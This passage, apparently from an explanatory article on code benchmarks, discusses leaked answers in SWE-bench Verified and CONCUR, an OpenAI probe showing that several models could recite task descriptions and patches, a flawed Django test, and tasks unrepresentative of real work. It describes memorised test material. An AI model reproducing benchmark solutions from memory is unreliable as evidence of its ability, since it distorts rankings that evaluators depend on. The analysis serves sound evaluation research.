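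Leaked answers are even harder to detect, because a program that a model has memorised is usually correct. A reviewer would rightly confirm it, and the precision measured by the audit would go up. OpenAI tested for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini recited a task's description and full patch, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier.

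Leaks and flawed tests can combine to distort a ranking. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced the parameter. A model that didn't recall this could write a reasonable solution and fail. It would then have more correct programs among its rejects (a higher r) than GPT-5.2, so its score would be too low by comparison. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve.

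CONCUR's textbook source creates a similar risk. Huang and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because the book's code is fragmentary and doesn't include the variants. That makes copying less likely, but a model may still have learned the underlying designs.

Finally, the tasks may not resemble the work that people want done. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Huang and colleagues excluded textbook problems that involved databases, user interfaces or outside libraries, and kept the number of threads small. These choices were sensible for an automatically graded benchmark, but a program that handles two threads correctly may fail on a busy server, and reviewers who judge it against the written task have no reason to mark it wrong.
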